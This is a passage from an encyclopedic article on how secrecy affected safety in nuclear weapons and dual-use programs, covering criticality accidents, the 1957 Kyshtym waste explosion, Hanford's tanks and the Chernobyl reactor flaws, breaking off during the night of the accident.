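# Secrecy and safety records in classified weapons and dual-use programs

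## What classification is and how it can affect safety

Since the Second World War, governments have developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons largely in secret. Many of these programs had serious accidents, which officials often hid, sometimes for decades. People still disagree about how much the secrecy itself added to the danger. Classification is the legal marking of information so that only approved people may see it, with penalties for disclosure. Critics say it shuts out the criticism that helps other industries find their faults. Defenders point to secret programs with good safety records. The dispute extends to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and weapons uses, such as nuclear reactors, pathogen research and, more recently, AI models.

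Two criticality accidents in the 1950s show how publication can affect safety. A criticality accident is an unintended nuclear chain reaction. It can start when too much plutonium or enriched uranium collects in a vessel of the wrong shape, and it releases a burst of radiation without exploding like a bomb. One happened on 30 December 1958 in a process vessel at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Although Los Alamos did secret work, it published an account of the accident. In a foreword printed in *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), Hugh Paxton, a veteran of the laboratory, recalls that publication "brought out obscure causes" that safety specialists then had to take into account. His colleague William Stratton compiled the available accounts of such accidents in the first edition of the review in 1967.

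The other accident took place on 15 March 1953 at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals. Two operators were drawing plutonium solution through a hose from two vessels into one when the chief operator saw foam. They moved the solution back, diluted it, cooled it and carried on. *A Brief History of Nuclear Criticality Accidents in Russia* (Vargo, 1999) reports that they had no radiation monitors and too little training to recognize what had happened, and that they told nobody. Two days later the chief operator showed symptoms of acute radiation sickness. Investigators found five liters of solution missing and put his dose at 1,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), which Vargo would expect to kill a man within a week. American specialists learned such details only in the 1990s. Vargo's account is based on notes he took at a training course in August 1997.

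The two cases show who could learn from each, but they do not show that secrecy prevented all learning or that publication ended accidents. After a second accident in 1957, Mayak set up a secret experiment to measure when uranium solutions become critical. In January 1958 the experiment's staff, in a hurry, unbolted the tank and tipped it to drain it. Their bodies reflected neutrons back into the liquid, and three of the four died within a week. Vargo attributes most of the Russian accidents to equipment whose shape did not rule out a chain reaction. Accidents also continued in the United States after publication. McLaughlin and colleagues list 22 accidents in processing plants up to 1999, 13 of them in Russia and seven in the United States, and five of the American ones came after the Los Alamos accident.

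### Restricted Data and the need to know

For most American secrets, an official decides whether the information needs protection, at what level and for how long, as Quist's *Security Classification of Information* explains. Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule, which the same work traces to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on making fissionable material and on using it for power. Anything that fits the definition is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists and only its release requires a decision. The 1946 Act allowed the government to release data that could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". A new Act in 1954 relaxed the test to "undue risk".

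The burden therefore falls on whoever wants to publish. An engineer's note on a faulty valve in a plutonium plant could meet the definition as readily as a drawing of a bomb. The rule also applies to people outside government. In 1950 *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies of an issue after officials objected to passages in an article on the hydrogen bomb.

A clearance is approval to see secrets, but it does not give access to all of them. Compartmentalization divides a secret program so that each person learns only what their own task requires, a principle called "need to know". General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb during World War II, wanted each man to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Compartmentalization limits what any one spy can betray, but it also served purposes besides security. Groves testified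 that scientists who saw the whole project would never do their own jobs, and his deputy Kenneth Nichols later described the secrecy as essential to keeping others from interfering with the project's command.

In *Closing the Circle*, a draft history, Department of Energy historians Gosling and Fehner (1994) find that compartmentalization kept the wartime sites from widely sharing what they learned about special hazards. Tight security also hampered the exchange of data between the radiation safety staffs at Chicago and Los Alamos.

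### Who ran the plants, and who policed them

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the American plants from the Army at the start of 1947. It owned the plants and hired companies and universities to run them: General Electric at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California at Los Alamos. Congress broke up the AEC in the mid-1970s and gave commercial nuclear power its own regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The weapons plants passed to a short-lived successor agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy (DOE).

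Throughout, these owners regulated themselves: the body running a hazardous plant also set and enforced its safety rules. *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that the law had allowed this since 1946. Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise DOE, without power to regulate it. The board, which itself existed under this arrangement, defended self-regulation by warning that an outside regulator could cause delay and so harm national security.

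In the Soviet Union, a directorate under the Council of Ministers ran the bomb program until 1953, when the Ministry of Medium Machine Building took over. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes an industry whose military and civil sides were not clearly separated and were both strictly secret. Rostekhnadzor's *History*, the Russian regulator's chronology, records a special inspectorate for nuclear safety inside the same ministry in 1972. A separate state committee for nuclear safety followed only in 1983.

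Self-regulation and classification are distinct. An agency can regulate itself publicly, and an outside regulator with security clearances can oversee classified work. The weapons plants were usually both self-regulated and classified, so it is hard to tell which practice caused the harm.

### Error correction in six steps

Error correction is the process in which people notice a fault, report it, diagnose it, share the finding, repair the fault and answer for it. Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, models this kind of learning as a continuous cycle and observes that the organization behind the space shuttle *Challenger* failed to deal with warning signals from earlier incidents. Secrecy is one of several things that can interrupt the process at any step.

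Operators can notice a fault only if they know the signs of danger. A strict need-to-know rule can leave them knowing the order in which to open the valves but not the reason for it. The Mayak operators of 1953 were in a similar position, although Vargo blames their training and does not mention secrecy. Secrecy law also limits whom workers can tell about a problem. A worker may tell a supervisor about a classified process but not a family doctor or a county health officer.

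Diagnosing a problem depends on specialists and records of earlier trouble, which may be held in another compartment. Diagnosis can also fail for reasons unrelated to secrecy. In the summer of 1961, a radiation alarm sounded at the Siberian Chemical Combine and the staff left the area. Portable instruments then showed nothing unusual, so the staff decided the alarm was false and restarted the process three hours later. A second burst of radiation exposed the operator to about 200 rads.

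Classification most directly affects the sharing of safety lessons, because it restricts who may be told. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020) lists the sharing of lessons among the reasons criticality accidents became rare, with none reported anywhere since 1999. It also lists common standards, sturdier design and closer oversight, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

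Safety repairs cost money, so someone must have the authority to require them. In 1947 the AEC appointed a board, made up mainly of outside experts, to inspect its plants. These experts were early examples of what are now called cleared outside reviewers, independent people with permission to see classified material. They had access and expertise but no power to compel changes. The board praised much of what it saw, especially radiation protection for workers. It also found "sloppy conditions" at Los Alamos and warned that continuing to dispose of radioactive waste by the existing methods presented "the gravest of problems". Gosling and Fehner report that managers sometimes fixed minor hazards within a day. However, the AEC largely ignored the board's proposals for reorganization and never created the health division the board had been counting on.

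The remaining step is to answer for the fault by explaining it in public, compensating those it hurt, and facing a penalty where one is due. People cannot demand an answer about an event they have never heard of. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, found in *Complex Cleanup* (1991) that DOE had "historically avoided public notification of releases" from the weapons plants.

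### Three claims that need different evidence

People arguing about secret programs tend to conflate three claims: that secrecy caused an accident, that it made the harm worse, and that it delayed the repair.

To show that secrecy caused an accident, one must name a person who lacked a particular fact, show that a secrecy rule kept it from them, and give grounds for thinking they would have used it to prevent the accident. A wartime story from Oak Ridge illustrates how hard this is. The chemist Harold Urey told a Senate committee in 1945 that staff at the Y-12 uranium plant learned about the risk of a chain reaction in their solutions only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. But J. M. Googin told Quist in 1988 that the staff already knew of the risk and had designed for it. By Googin's account, the visitor only proposed a wider margin, and later measurements showed that the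 original equipment would have been safe. Either account could be unreliable, since Urey spoke while atomic scientists were campaigning against tight postwar controls and Googin spoke four decades after the event. The danger may have been real, but the case is weaker evidence against compartmentalization than critics sometimes suggest.

To show that secrecy made the harm from an accident worse, whether or not it caused the accident, researchers need records of who was in danger and when, and of what officials knew at the time. They also need to show that people or their doctors could have done something practical with a warning. Secret programs tend to leave incomplete records of these things. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the available data could neither demonstrate nor rule out harm to the public around the American weapons plants.

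Evidence of delay consists mostly of the dates when someone inside first understood the fault, when those able to repair it learned of it, and when they acted. An investigator also has to rule out money and competing priorities as causes. The AEC's commissioners had the board's warning about waste by 1948, so secrecy did not keep the facts from them. They thought waste unimportant and treated it mainly as a matter of public relations. Secrecy could have prolonged the problem only by keeping outsiders from pressing them to act, which can be tested by checking whether repairs sped up once outsiders found out.

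### Two theories of accidents

Social scientists have two main theories of why hazardous organizations have accidents or avoid them. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the theory in terms of two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways operators don't foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow expects a system with both properties to have accidents eventually, however well it is managed. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as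 a safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applied normal accident theory to American nuclear weapons and gave more weight to politics. Organizations have reasons to deny fault and report selectively, and secrecy makes both easier, so the lessons of a near miss may never reach the people who need them. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found a series of close calls in a program whose safety record had looked excellent. A clean public record is therefore weak evidence of safety when the program also decides what the public may see.

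High reliability theory is more hopeful. Researchers studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and fire crews, and concluded that some organizations run dangerous operations with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features they credit, including redundancy, constant training, a strong safety culture, authority for the people closest to the danger, and learning from near misses. Some secret military programs have this kind of discipline, and the usual example is the US Navy's nuclear reactor program.

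Dulac and colleagues extend a critique that Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) published in *Organization Studies*, and they find fault with both camps. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft well apart, and that researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could call off flying in bad weather. They also fault Perrow for considering hardly any remedy except redundancy, when engineers can often remove a hazard altogether. For example, engineers can prevent a criticality accident by using a vessel so narrow that a chain reaction cannot sustain itself, however carelessly someone fills it. Operators of a plant built this way need less knowledge of the hazard, so compartmentalization does less harm there, although the designer still has to understand the hazard.

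Reliability theorists say their subjects "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with need-to-know rules. A secret organization might meet that standard by telling each crew everything about its own plant, but it would find it harder to tell them about accidents at other plants.

### The case for secrecy

Nuclear weapons are so destructive that slowing their spread, to terrorists as much as to hostile states, is worth considerable inconvenience. A Department of Energy booklet uses this reasoning to justify the whole classification system. There is evidence that secrecy can work. In 1940, physicists in America withheld a paper showing that carbon would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement but got it wrong, so they turned to heavy water and never had enough of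 it. Quist suggests that the German bomb effort might have gone quite differently if they had read the paper.

The advantage of secrecy may not last. In November 1945 Groves asked a committee of scientists under the physicist Richard Tolman what the government should release. According to Quist, the committee saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but expected the same policy to weaken the country "disastrously" over perhaps twenty. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland, who held no clearance, prepared a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to block publication but later dropped the case. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, uses the case to ask whether the information was still secret.

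These arguments concern design secrets, which tell a reader how to build a weapon. Safety secrets, such as what leaked, who breathed it and which part failed, are different. American rules partly reflect this difference by forbidding officials to classify information in order to hide mistakes. Such lines are hard to draw, however. The first draft of the 1946 Act would have freed basic science and restricted only technical know-how. One witness told the Senate that the two ran into each other "in indescribable confusion", and Congress ended up controlling nearly everything.

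Safety information can have military value. The amount of fission gas leaving a plant's stack is a clue to how much plutonium the plant makes. In 1980 Congress let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold the location of equipment vital to a reactor's safety, because a saboteur could use that information to choose targets. Los Alamos was able to describe its 1958 accident without revealing a bomb's design. In 1997 Vargo's Russian hosts talked freely about accidents from decades before but were reluctant to discuss one that had happened that June at Sarov, a weapons laboratory. Vargo took their reluctance as a sign that the accident may have involved actual weapon components.

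## Kyshtym: a waste explosion that two governments kept quiet

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, and the wind carried part of its contents across the southern Urals. The accident was far larger than the chain reaction that operators hid at the plant in 1953. It is named after Kyshtym, a town about 10 kilometers west of the plant. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989. The CIA began collecting reports of it in 1958 and released some of them in 1977, after an American citizens' group requested them.

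### How the tank exploded

Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a liquid so radioactive that it heats itself. Mayak stored this waste, mostly nitrate compounds, in water-cooled metal tanks inside concrete vaults. Each tank held 70 to 80 tons when full and had gauges for temperature and liquid level.

In September 1957 the temperature-control system on tank 14 failed, and too little cooling water reached it. The waste grew hotter until all its water had boiled away. The nitrate salts left behind kept heating, to between 330 and 350 °C. Nitrates supply oxygen to whatever is burning, which is why manufacturers put them in explosives. The tank blew up at 4:20 in the afternoon in a chemical explosion, with no nuclear chain reaction.

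The tank held about 20 million curies (a curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second). About nine tenths fell within 5 kilometers as coarse particles. The other 2 million curies drifted north-northeast and settled within 11 hours along a strip now called the East Urals Radioactive Trace. Strontium-90, which the body stores in bone, was a small part of the mixture but became the main long-term danger. Surveyors found it at no less than twice the normal background level across 23,000 square kilometers, where about 270,000 people lived. The authorities classed only the worst 1,000 square kilometers as contaminated.

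No evidence links the cooling failure to a secrecy rule. The effects of secrecy are easier to see in what happened to the villagers.

### A slow evacuation

Mayak's specialists measured radiation along the trace that same night, as far as 105 kilometers out. Within two weeks the authorities had moved 1,100 people from the three nearest villages. Another 2,280 people, from seven settlements, left about 250 days after the explosion, and about 8,300 more left between 11 and 22 months after it. By then these last residents had already received nearly all of their radiation dose, so losing their homes spared them little further exposure.

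Much of the delay had ordinary causes. The authorities lacked decent housing for people. They had no legal limits for radioactivity in food until May 1958. Only one laboratory in two provinces, Mayak's own, could test food for it. Inspectors removed 2 to 3 percent of the food and fodder that households along the trace used in a year.

Secrecy added to the exposure in at least one way. In early 1958 the authorities closed off 700 square kilometers and posted police, but local people kept using part of the land. They were short of clean pasture and hayfields, and they had no official information about the contamination. Some might have taken the risk anyway, but without that information they could not judge how serious it was.

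### The Techa River and the cancer studies

Mayak had been contaminating its neighbors for years before the explosion. Between 1949 and 1951 it released about 76 million cubic meters of liquid waste, containing some 3 million curies, into the Techa River. Hanford also returned reactor cooling water to a river, but the Columbia is far larger than the Techa. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a Los Alamos study, put the Techa's flow at 95 to 130 cubic feet per second, compared with an average of 121,000 for the Columbia at Hanford.

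Doctors who examined villagers after the explosion found no acute radiation sickness. Blood counts fell in the most exposed villages and recovered within three to five years. A lack of information about doses made the doctors' work harder. Researchers in Chelyabinsk drew their first general conclusions about the accident's effects in 1975, but these did not appear in open publications until 1990. Foreign scientists joined the work after the Cold War. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes Norwegian and European Union projects with Russian colleagues from the mid-1990s.

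The main study of the fallout trace followed 21,427 residents for 50 years. Their average dose to the stomach, which the researchers used as a proxy for most organs, was 28 milligray, or about 3 rads. The risk of dying from a solid cancer (any cancer except those of the blood and lymph) rose by about 6 percent for every 100 milligray. The researchers attributed 26 of the recorded solid cancer deaths, or 2.5 percent, to radiation. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 12.5 percent per 100 milligray, so the true effect could be close to nothing or twice the estimate. The result also depends heavily on the few people with the highest doses, and about a third of the cohort had moved away or dropped out of the records.

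A separate study of people along the Techa found almost the same risk per unit of dose, 6.1 percent for every 100 milligray. The agreement makes both results more believable because one group was exposed through the air and land and the other through the river. Both studies cover villagers, so they leave out anyone harmed inside the plant.

### How the news came out

Rumors reached the West within months. Many of the CIA's early reports appear in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces a 1978 briefing for its members. In May 1958, Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels Fair were saying that everyone at home knew of an accidental atomic explosion. According to a March 1959 report, all the shops selling milk and meat in the town of Kamensk-Uralskiy had closed, and fresh supplies arrived two days later by train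 and truck. A few leading citizens enraged other residents by wearing personal radiation counters.

The fullest account dates from February 1961. The informant said that an explosion had wrecked part of the nuclear plant near Kyshtym, and that some contaminated villages had been burned down after their residents left with only the clothes they wore. In August 1960 he had seen signs at a bridge forbidding drinking from the Techa. He could not say whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical. He dated it to March 1958, while other informants placed it anywhere from the winter of 1957 to May 1961.

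Newspapers in Copenhagen and Austria printed versions of the story in 1958 and 1959, but it attracted little notice until late 1976. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist living in England, then wrote in *New Scientist* that buried nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals and killed hundreds of people. To support this, he used the species listed in published Soviet studies of radioactivity in wild plants and animals to work out where the scientists had been. He concluded that they had studied a contaminated area of probably more than a thousand square miles. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, remembered driving through part of it around 1960. Road signs told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometers, and only the chimneys of the houses were standing.

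American officials doubted Medvedev, partly because they were looking in the wrong place. They understood him to mean the town of Blagoveshchensk, on the western side of the Urals. CIA photo analysts searched there in December 1976 and found no waste site. In January 1978 Dale Myers, DOE's under secretary, told a congressional committee chairman that his department had been "unable to conceive of a credible accident" in which radioactive waste exploded. He assumed that the Soviets stored their most radioactive liquid in modern steel tanks, much as the Americans did. That year an American delegation showed Soviet nuclear officials a *New York Times* article about the accident. The officials replied that they knew nothing of it and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants, which may have been true in a compartmentalized system.

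Soran and Stillman, who wrote their study at DOE's request, accepted that the land was contaminated but rejected the claim that waste had exploded. They assumed that Mayak resembled Hanford and blamed leaking reactor fuel, acid fumes from a 150-meter smokestack and careless waste disposal. They were right that waste had polluted the river, but a waste tank had also exploded. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) compares such doubts with Soviet files that opened later and finds Medvedev "much closer to the truth". His figure of hundreds dead is less well supported, at least for the villagers.

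Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had meanwhile repeated Medvedev's analysis using more than 150 Soviet papers. In *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident*, Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach (1979) agreed with him about the contaminated zone. They linked it to an accident that had released fission wastes into the air in a version published in *Science*, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980). Auerbach also briefed the NRC commissioners. All of this work relied on open literature, which Soviet scientists had been allowed to publish as long as they didn't mention the accident. Moscow officially admitted the accident in June 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, it confirmed that a waste tank had exploded and that 10,000 people had had to leave.

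### Did the CIA keep quiet to protect the nuclear industry?

Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, argues that informants and aerial photographs had given the CIA a clear picture of the accident by 1960. In his view, the agency withheld this information from the public to protect the image of the young nuclear industry and to prevent questions about Hanford.

The released papers support only part of this. They show that the CIA knew early on of a serious accident near Kyshtym, but the informants disagreed about the date and did not identify waste as the cause. The agency may have known more than it released. In 1977 it withheld 15 documents and cut passages from 11 others, citing classification, the protection of its sources and personal privacy.

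The best evidence of the CIA's motive for keeping quiet is a secret 1978 memo to its director, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*. A panel of advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account to end exaggerated stories in the press. The memo advised against it, noting that nobody was pressing the agency for more and that, with Americans arguing about nuclear power and waste storage, the CIA could "get caught in the middle". Nuclear politics did influence the decision, but the concern expressed was for the CIA itself. The memo also called a massive explosion in a waste store "scientifically incredible", so it was not an attempt to hide a known danger, and the account the panel wanted would probably have reassured the public about nuclear waste. The memo was written 21 years after the explosion and does not explain the silence of the early years.

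DOE had a more direct interest because it owned Hanford. Myers told Congress that DOE had known of the accident before the CIA released its reports. He was correct that the reports did not show that waste caused the accident. His broader assurance that waste could not credibly explode was much weaker, because people at Hanford already had reason to doubt it.

### What Hanford's engineers knew

Hanford kept its liquid waste in underground tanks, which eventually numbered 177. In the 1950s its chemists needed more room in the tanks, so they added ferrocyanide, a compound that binds radioactive cesium and carries it to the bottom. Operators could then drain the remaining liquid into the ground. Cash, Meacham and colleagues report in *Resolution of the Hanford Site Ferrocyanide Safety Issue* that about 140 metric tons of ferrocyanide ended up in 18 tanks between 1953 and early 1958. The tanks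 also held nitrate, and ferrocyanide mixed with nitrate can explode if it is concentrated, dry and hotter than about 250 °C.

Even if news of the explosion in the Urals had arrived promptly, most of the ferrocyanide would already have been in the tanks. But the news could have led someone to ask what would happen if one of those tanks dried out and overheated, as tank 14 had. Instead, during a program that ran from 1966 to 1976, operators deliberately heated three of the ferrocyanide tanks to as much as 125 °C to evaporate water.

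Hanford's staff found the danger without Soviet help. *Danger of Explosion at Nuclear Plant Covered Up, Energy Dept. Probe Says* (Lippman, 1990) reported that an internal DOE investigation found officials and contractors had known since the 1970s that the tanks could explode, but had neither told their superiors nor fixed the problem. One tank, 101-SY, regularly released hydrogen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Belching’ Caldron Is No. 1 Nuclear Waste Problem*, DOE and its contractors had known for 13 years by 1990 that it was producing volatile gases. They therefore found out in about 1977, shortly before Myers wrote to Congress.

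The ferrocyanide warning also reached the public late. In 1984 a DOE laboratory finished a study whose worst case, which it considered highly improbable, was an explosion equal to 36 tons of TNT. The public did not see the study until the summer of 1989. In the meantime, DOE published an environmental assessment stating that an explosion would expose people outside the site to no more radiation than they normally receive. GAO's *Consequences of Explosion of Hanford's Single-Shell Tanks Are Understated* (1990) disputed this, calculating that the dose could reach 7.3 rems, about 19 times what an average American received in a year, although the actual dose would probably be lower.

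The claim that Soviet and American secrecy kept Hanford's engineers from learning in time is therefore only partly right. They lacked a real example of a waste tank exploding, which might have made the danger harder to dismiss. But they had their own evidence and did little with it, which the DOE investigators blamed on complacency, poor management and a lack of discipline. A Westinghouse executive at Hanford denied any plot to keep the matter quiet. He said the hydrogen had been in safety reports for years and was so well known that it "wasn't a high priority".

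The Soviet admission allowed outsiders to cite Kyshtym when questioning the safety of American nuclear waste. DOE had estimated that an explosion at Savannah River, its plutonium plant in South Carolina, would put only one of a tank's roughly one million gallons into the air. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Fiddling as Nuclear Disaster Brews* (1989), used the Kyshtym figures to attack that estimate. Senator John Glenn raised Kyshtym at a 1990 hearing on Hanford. DOE's waste director, who had recently visited the site, answered that Hanford kept its waste too cool for the same thing to happen.

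In November 1990 Congress ordered DOE to draw up a "watch list" of Hanford tanks that might release high-level waste. The law, *Safety measures for waste tanks at Hanford Nuclear Reservation*, also required emergency plans by March 1991 and barred DOE from adding waste to a listed tank unless it had no safer alternative. *Operating watch list tanks* counts 53 listed tanks, while *Hanford Cleanup*, by the local environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper, counts 64.

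DOE then sampled the waste and found that nearly all the ferrocyanide was gone. Cash and colleagues explain that four decades of heat, radiation and alkaline chemicals had broken it down, and that the deliberate heating had sped this up. DOE declared the ferrocyanide problem closed in December 1996. The earlier alarm was still reasonable, because nobody knew what was in the tanks until DOE sampled them.

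### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

Sixty years after the explosion, a release from the same region came to light much faster. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive fission product. Scientists used the measurements to trace the cloud to the Mayak region. They estimated the release at roughly 5,400 curies, less than a third of one percent of the radioactivity that drifted away from Mayak in 1957. Rosatom, the Russian state corporation that owns the plant, denied responsibility.

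Foreign instruments had made it impossible to hide the release, but they could not show which equipment had failed or whether another plant had the same weakness. Engineers elsewhere still depended on the operator for that information.

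## Chernobyl: reactor flaws withheld from the operators

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, an engineer at reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds, power surged and the reactor blew apart. Its designers had known for more than two years that the shutdown rods could briefly speed up the chain reaction, but had not explained this to the operators. The link between secrecy and the accident is stronger here than at Mayak, but less direct than people often suppose.

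### A reactor from the weapons ministry

Chernobyl made electricity for civilians, but its reactor type, the RBMK, descended from the reactors that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. Both types used graphite to slow neutrons and ran cooling water through separate tubes. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the bomb program, was in charge of the RBMK's design, while the Ministry of Power ran Chernobyl. The weapons ministry kept control of the first RBMK station, near Leningrad. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reports that the station's first director brought his key staff from the ministry's sites in the Urals and Siberia.

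Reactivity measures whether a chain reaction is growing or dying away. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the slowing of neutrons, so apart from cooling, the water mainly absorbs neutrons. Steam absorbs far fewer. When the water boils, more neutrons remain to split uranium, the power rises, and more water boils. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a bubble of steam. World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that in a new RBMK core the coefficient is negative, so boiling slows the reaction. It turned positive as the fuel burned up and operators took out the extra neutron absorbers that a fresh core needs.

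Reactivity can be measured in units of beta, the small share of neutrons that fuel gives off after a delay. These delayed neutrons make a reactor controllable. Once reactivity exceeds one beta, the chain reaction can grow without them, too fast for any operator or control rod to stop. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that losing all the cooling water from a well-used core would add four to five beta of reactivity. The designers had calculated that such a loss would shut the reactor down.

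The other flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most of them had a length of graphite hanging below to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. The graphite was shorter than the core, and with the rod fully raised it sat in the middle, with 1.25 meters of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced the lower column of water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so a shutdown could add reactivity at the bottom of the core for the first few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl Through the Mist of Decades* adds that the core was so large that power could climb quickly in one part while it fell in another.

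### The number the operators misunderstood

Both flaws grew worse as operators pulled control rods out, because inserted rods weakened the effect of boiling, had less water beneath their graphite, and began to absorb neutrons sooner during a shutdown. The operating reactivity margin is roughly the number of rods still in the core. After the accident, researchers found that pressing the emergency button cut reactivity sharply with a margin of about 30 rods but raised it for the first eight seconds with a margin of 7.

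The operating manual required the chief engineer's permission to run with a reactivity margin of fewer than 26 rods and an immediate shutdown at 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at Chernobyl and other stations thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. The manual supported that reading, since it did not list the margin among the important parameters or indicate that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The control room had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 meters from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to gather the measurements and calculate it.

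### Warnings from 1975 to 1984

Early on 30 November 1975, operators at Leningrad's first reactor were taking a turbine out of service for repair. Yusov and colleagues write that an engineer disconnected the wrong generator, which was running at full load, and automatic protection shut the reactor down. In the accident that followed, a fuel channel broke apart and radioactivity escaped. The crew had been running with a margin well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. But in 1976 a commission of the weapons ministry recognized that the design was at fault and called for a faster shutdown system.

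The managers of other RBMK stations did not learn the real cause of the Leningrad accident, and the IAEA found that Chernobyl's operators knew neither its nature nor its causes. They received the new limits of 15 and 26 rods without being told the reason for them. The stations were not completely cut off from each other. Yusov and colleagues mention that Vitaly Borets, an engineer from Chernobyl, was training at Leningrad at the time, although he did not see the accident itself.

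In 1980 NIKIET, the reactor's design institute, listed the conditions that made an RBMK dangerous. The list included a low margin, which pushed nearly all the reactor's feedbacks in the wrong direction.

On 9 September 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's first reactor and radioactivity escaped again. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reported on the accident the next day. In publishing the report, the Wilson Center (1982) notes that the authorities classified information about the accident. According to Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021), the KGB took measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

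KGB officers kept collecting criticism of the reactors. In May 1983 the head of a KGB department in Moscow concluded that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl stations were extremely dangerous (Samoilov, 1983, *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*). In August 1984 another officer passed specialists' doubts about Chernobyl's reactors to the KGB office in Pripyat, the town beside the station (Turko, 1984, *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*). The archive's summary of that report mentions missing protective layers and other structural flaws, but not the control rods.

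Accounts differ on who read such reports. The introduction to *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB*, a published collection of the files, lists senior KGB officials, the Communist Party and the Ukrainian government as readers. According to LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026), the warnings went only to the Party, and not to the ministry or to specialists. Neither account mentions the reactor operators as recipients.

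The most important warning came late in 1983, when physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the rod effect directly. They found the same effect that winter at Chernobyl's new fourth reactor, the one that later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity after a drop to half power. The institute expected closer study to reveal "other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many of them operators could withdraw completely.

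On 2 February 1984 NIKIET wrote to other organizations and to every RBMK station to say it intended to allow no more than 150 of the 211 rods to be fully raised, with the rest at least half a meter into the core. Nobody put the limit into the manuals. Many specialists apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Even this limit was too loose, since a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods.

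*The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post quoting a history of the industry, counts at least 13 serious power-reactor accidents before 1986 and describes how officials kept them secret even from managers and operators. That account fits the Leningrad accident well but the rod flaw less well, because the designers did notify the stations of the flaw in the letter. They failed to change the rods, rewrite the manual or make sure that the operators understood the danger.

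### The night of 26 April

The crew wanted to test whether a turbine still spinning after its steam supply stopped could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They began reducing power at 1:06 a.m. on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By 7:10 a.m. the computer showed a margin of 13.2, at which the manual required a shutdown, but the crew carried on. They had some reason to doubt the figure, because an engineer had noted in the log that the program was leaving out 12 rods. They would have had a better reason to stop if they had known that the emergency shutdown depended on the margin. This violation did not cause the accident, because the margin had recovered to 26 by late evening.

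In the afternoon the controller of the Kyiv power grid asked the crew to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at about half power until 11:10 p.m. At 12:28 a.m., while an engineer was switching between control systems, power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30. Investigators never established why. At low power, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the core and makes it hard to raise the power again. The crew overcame this effect by pulling out more control rods.

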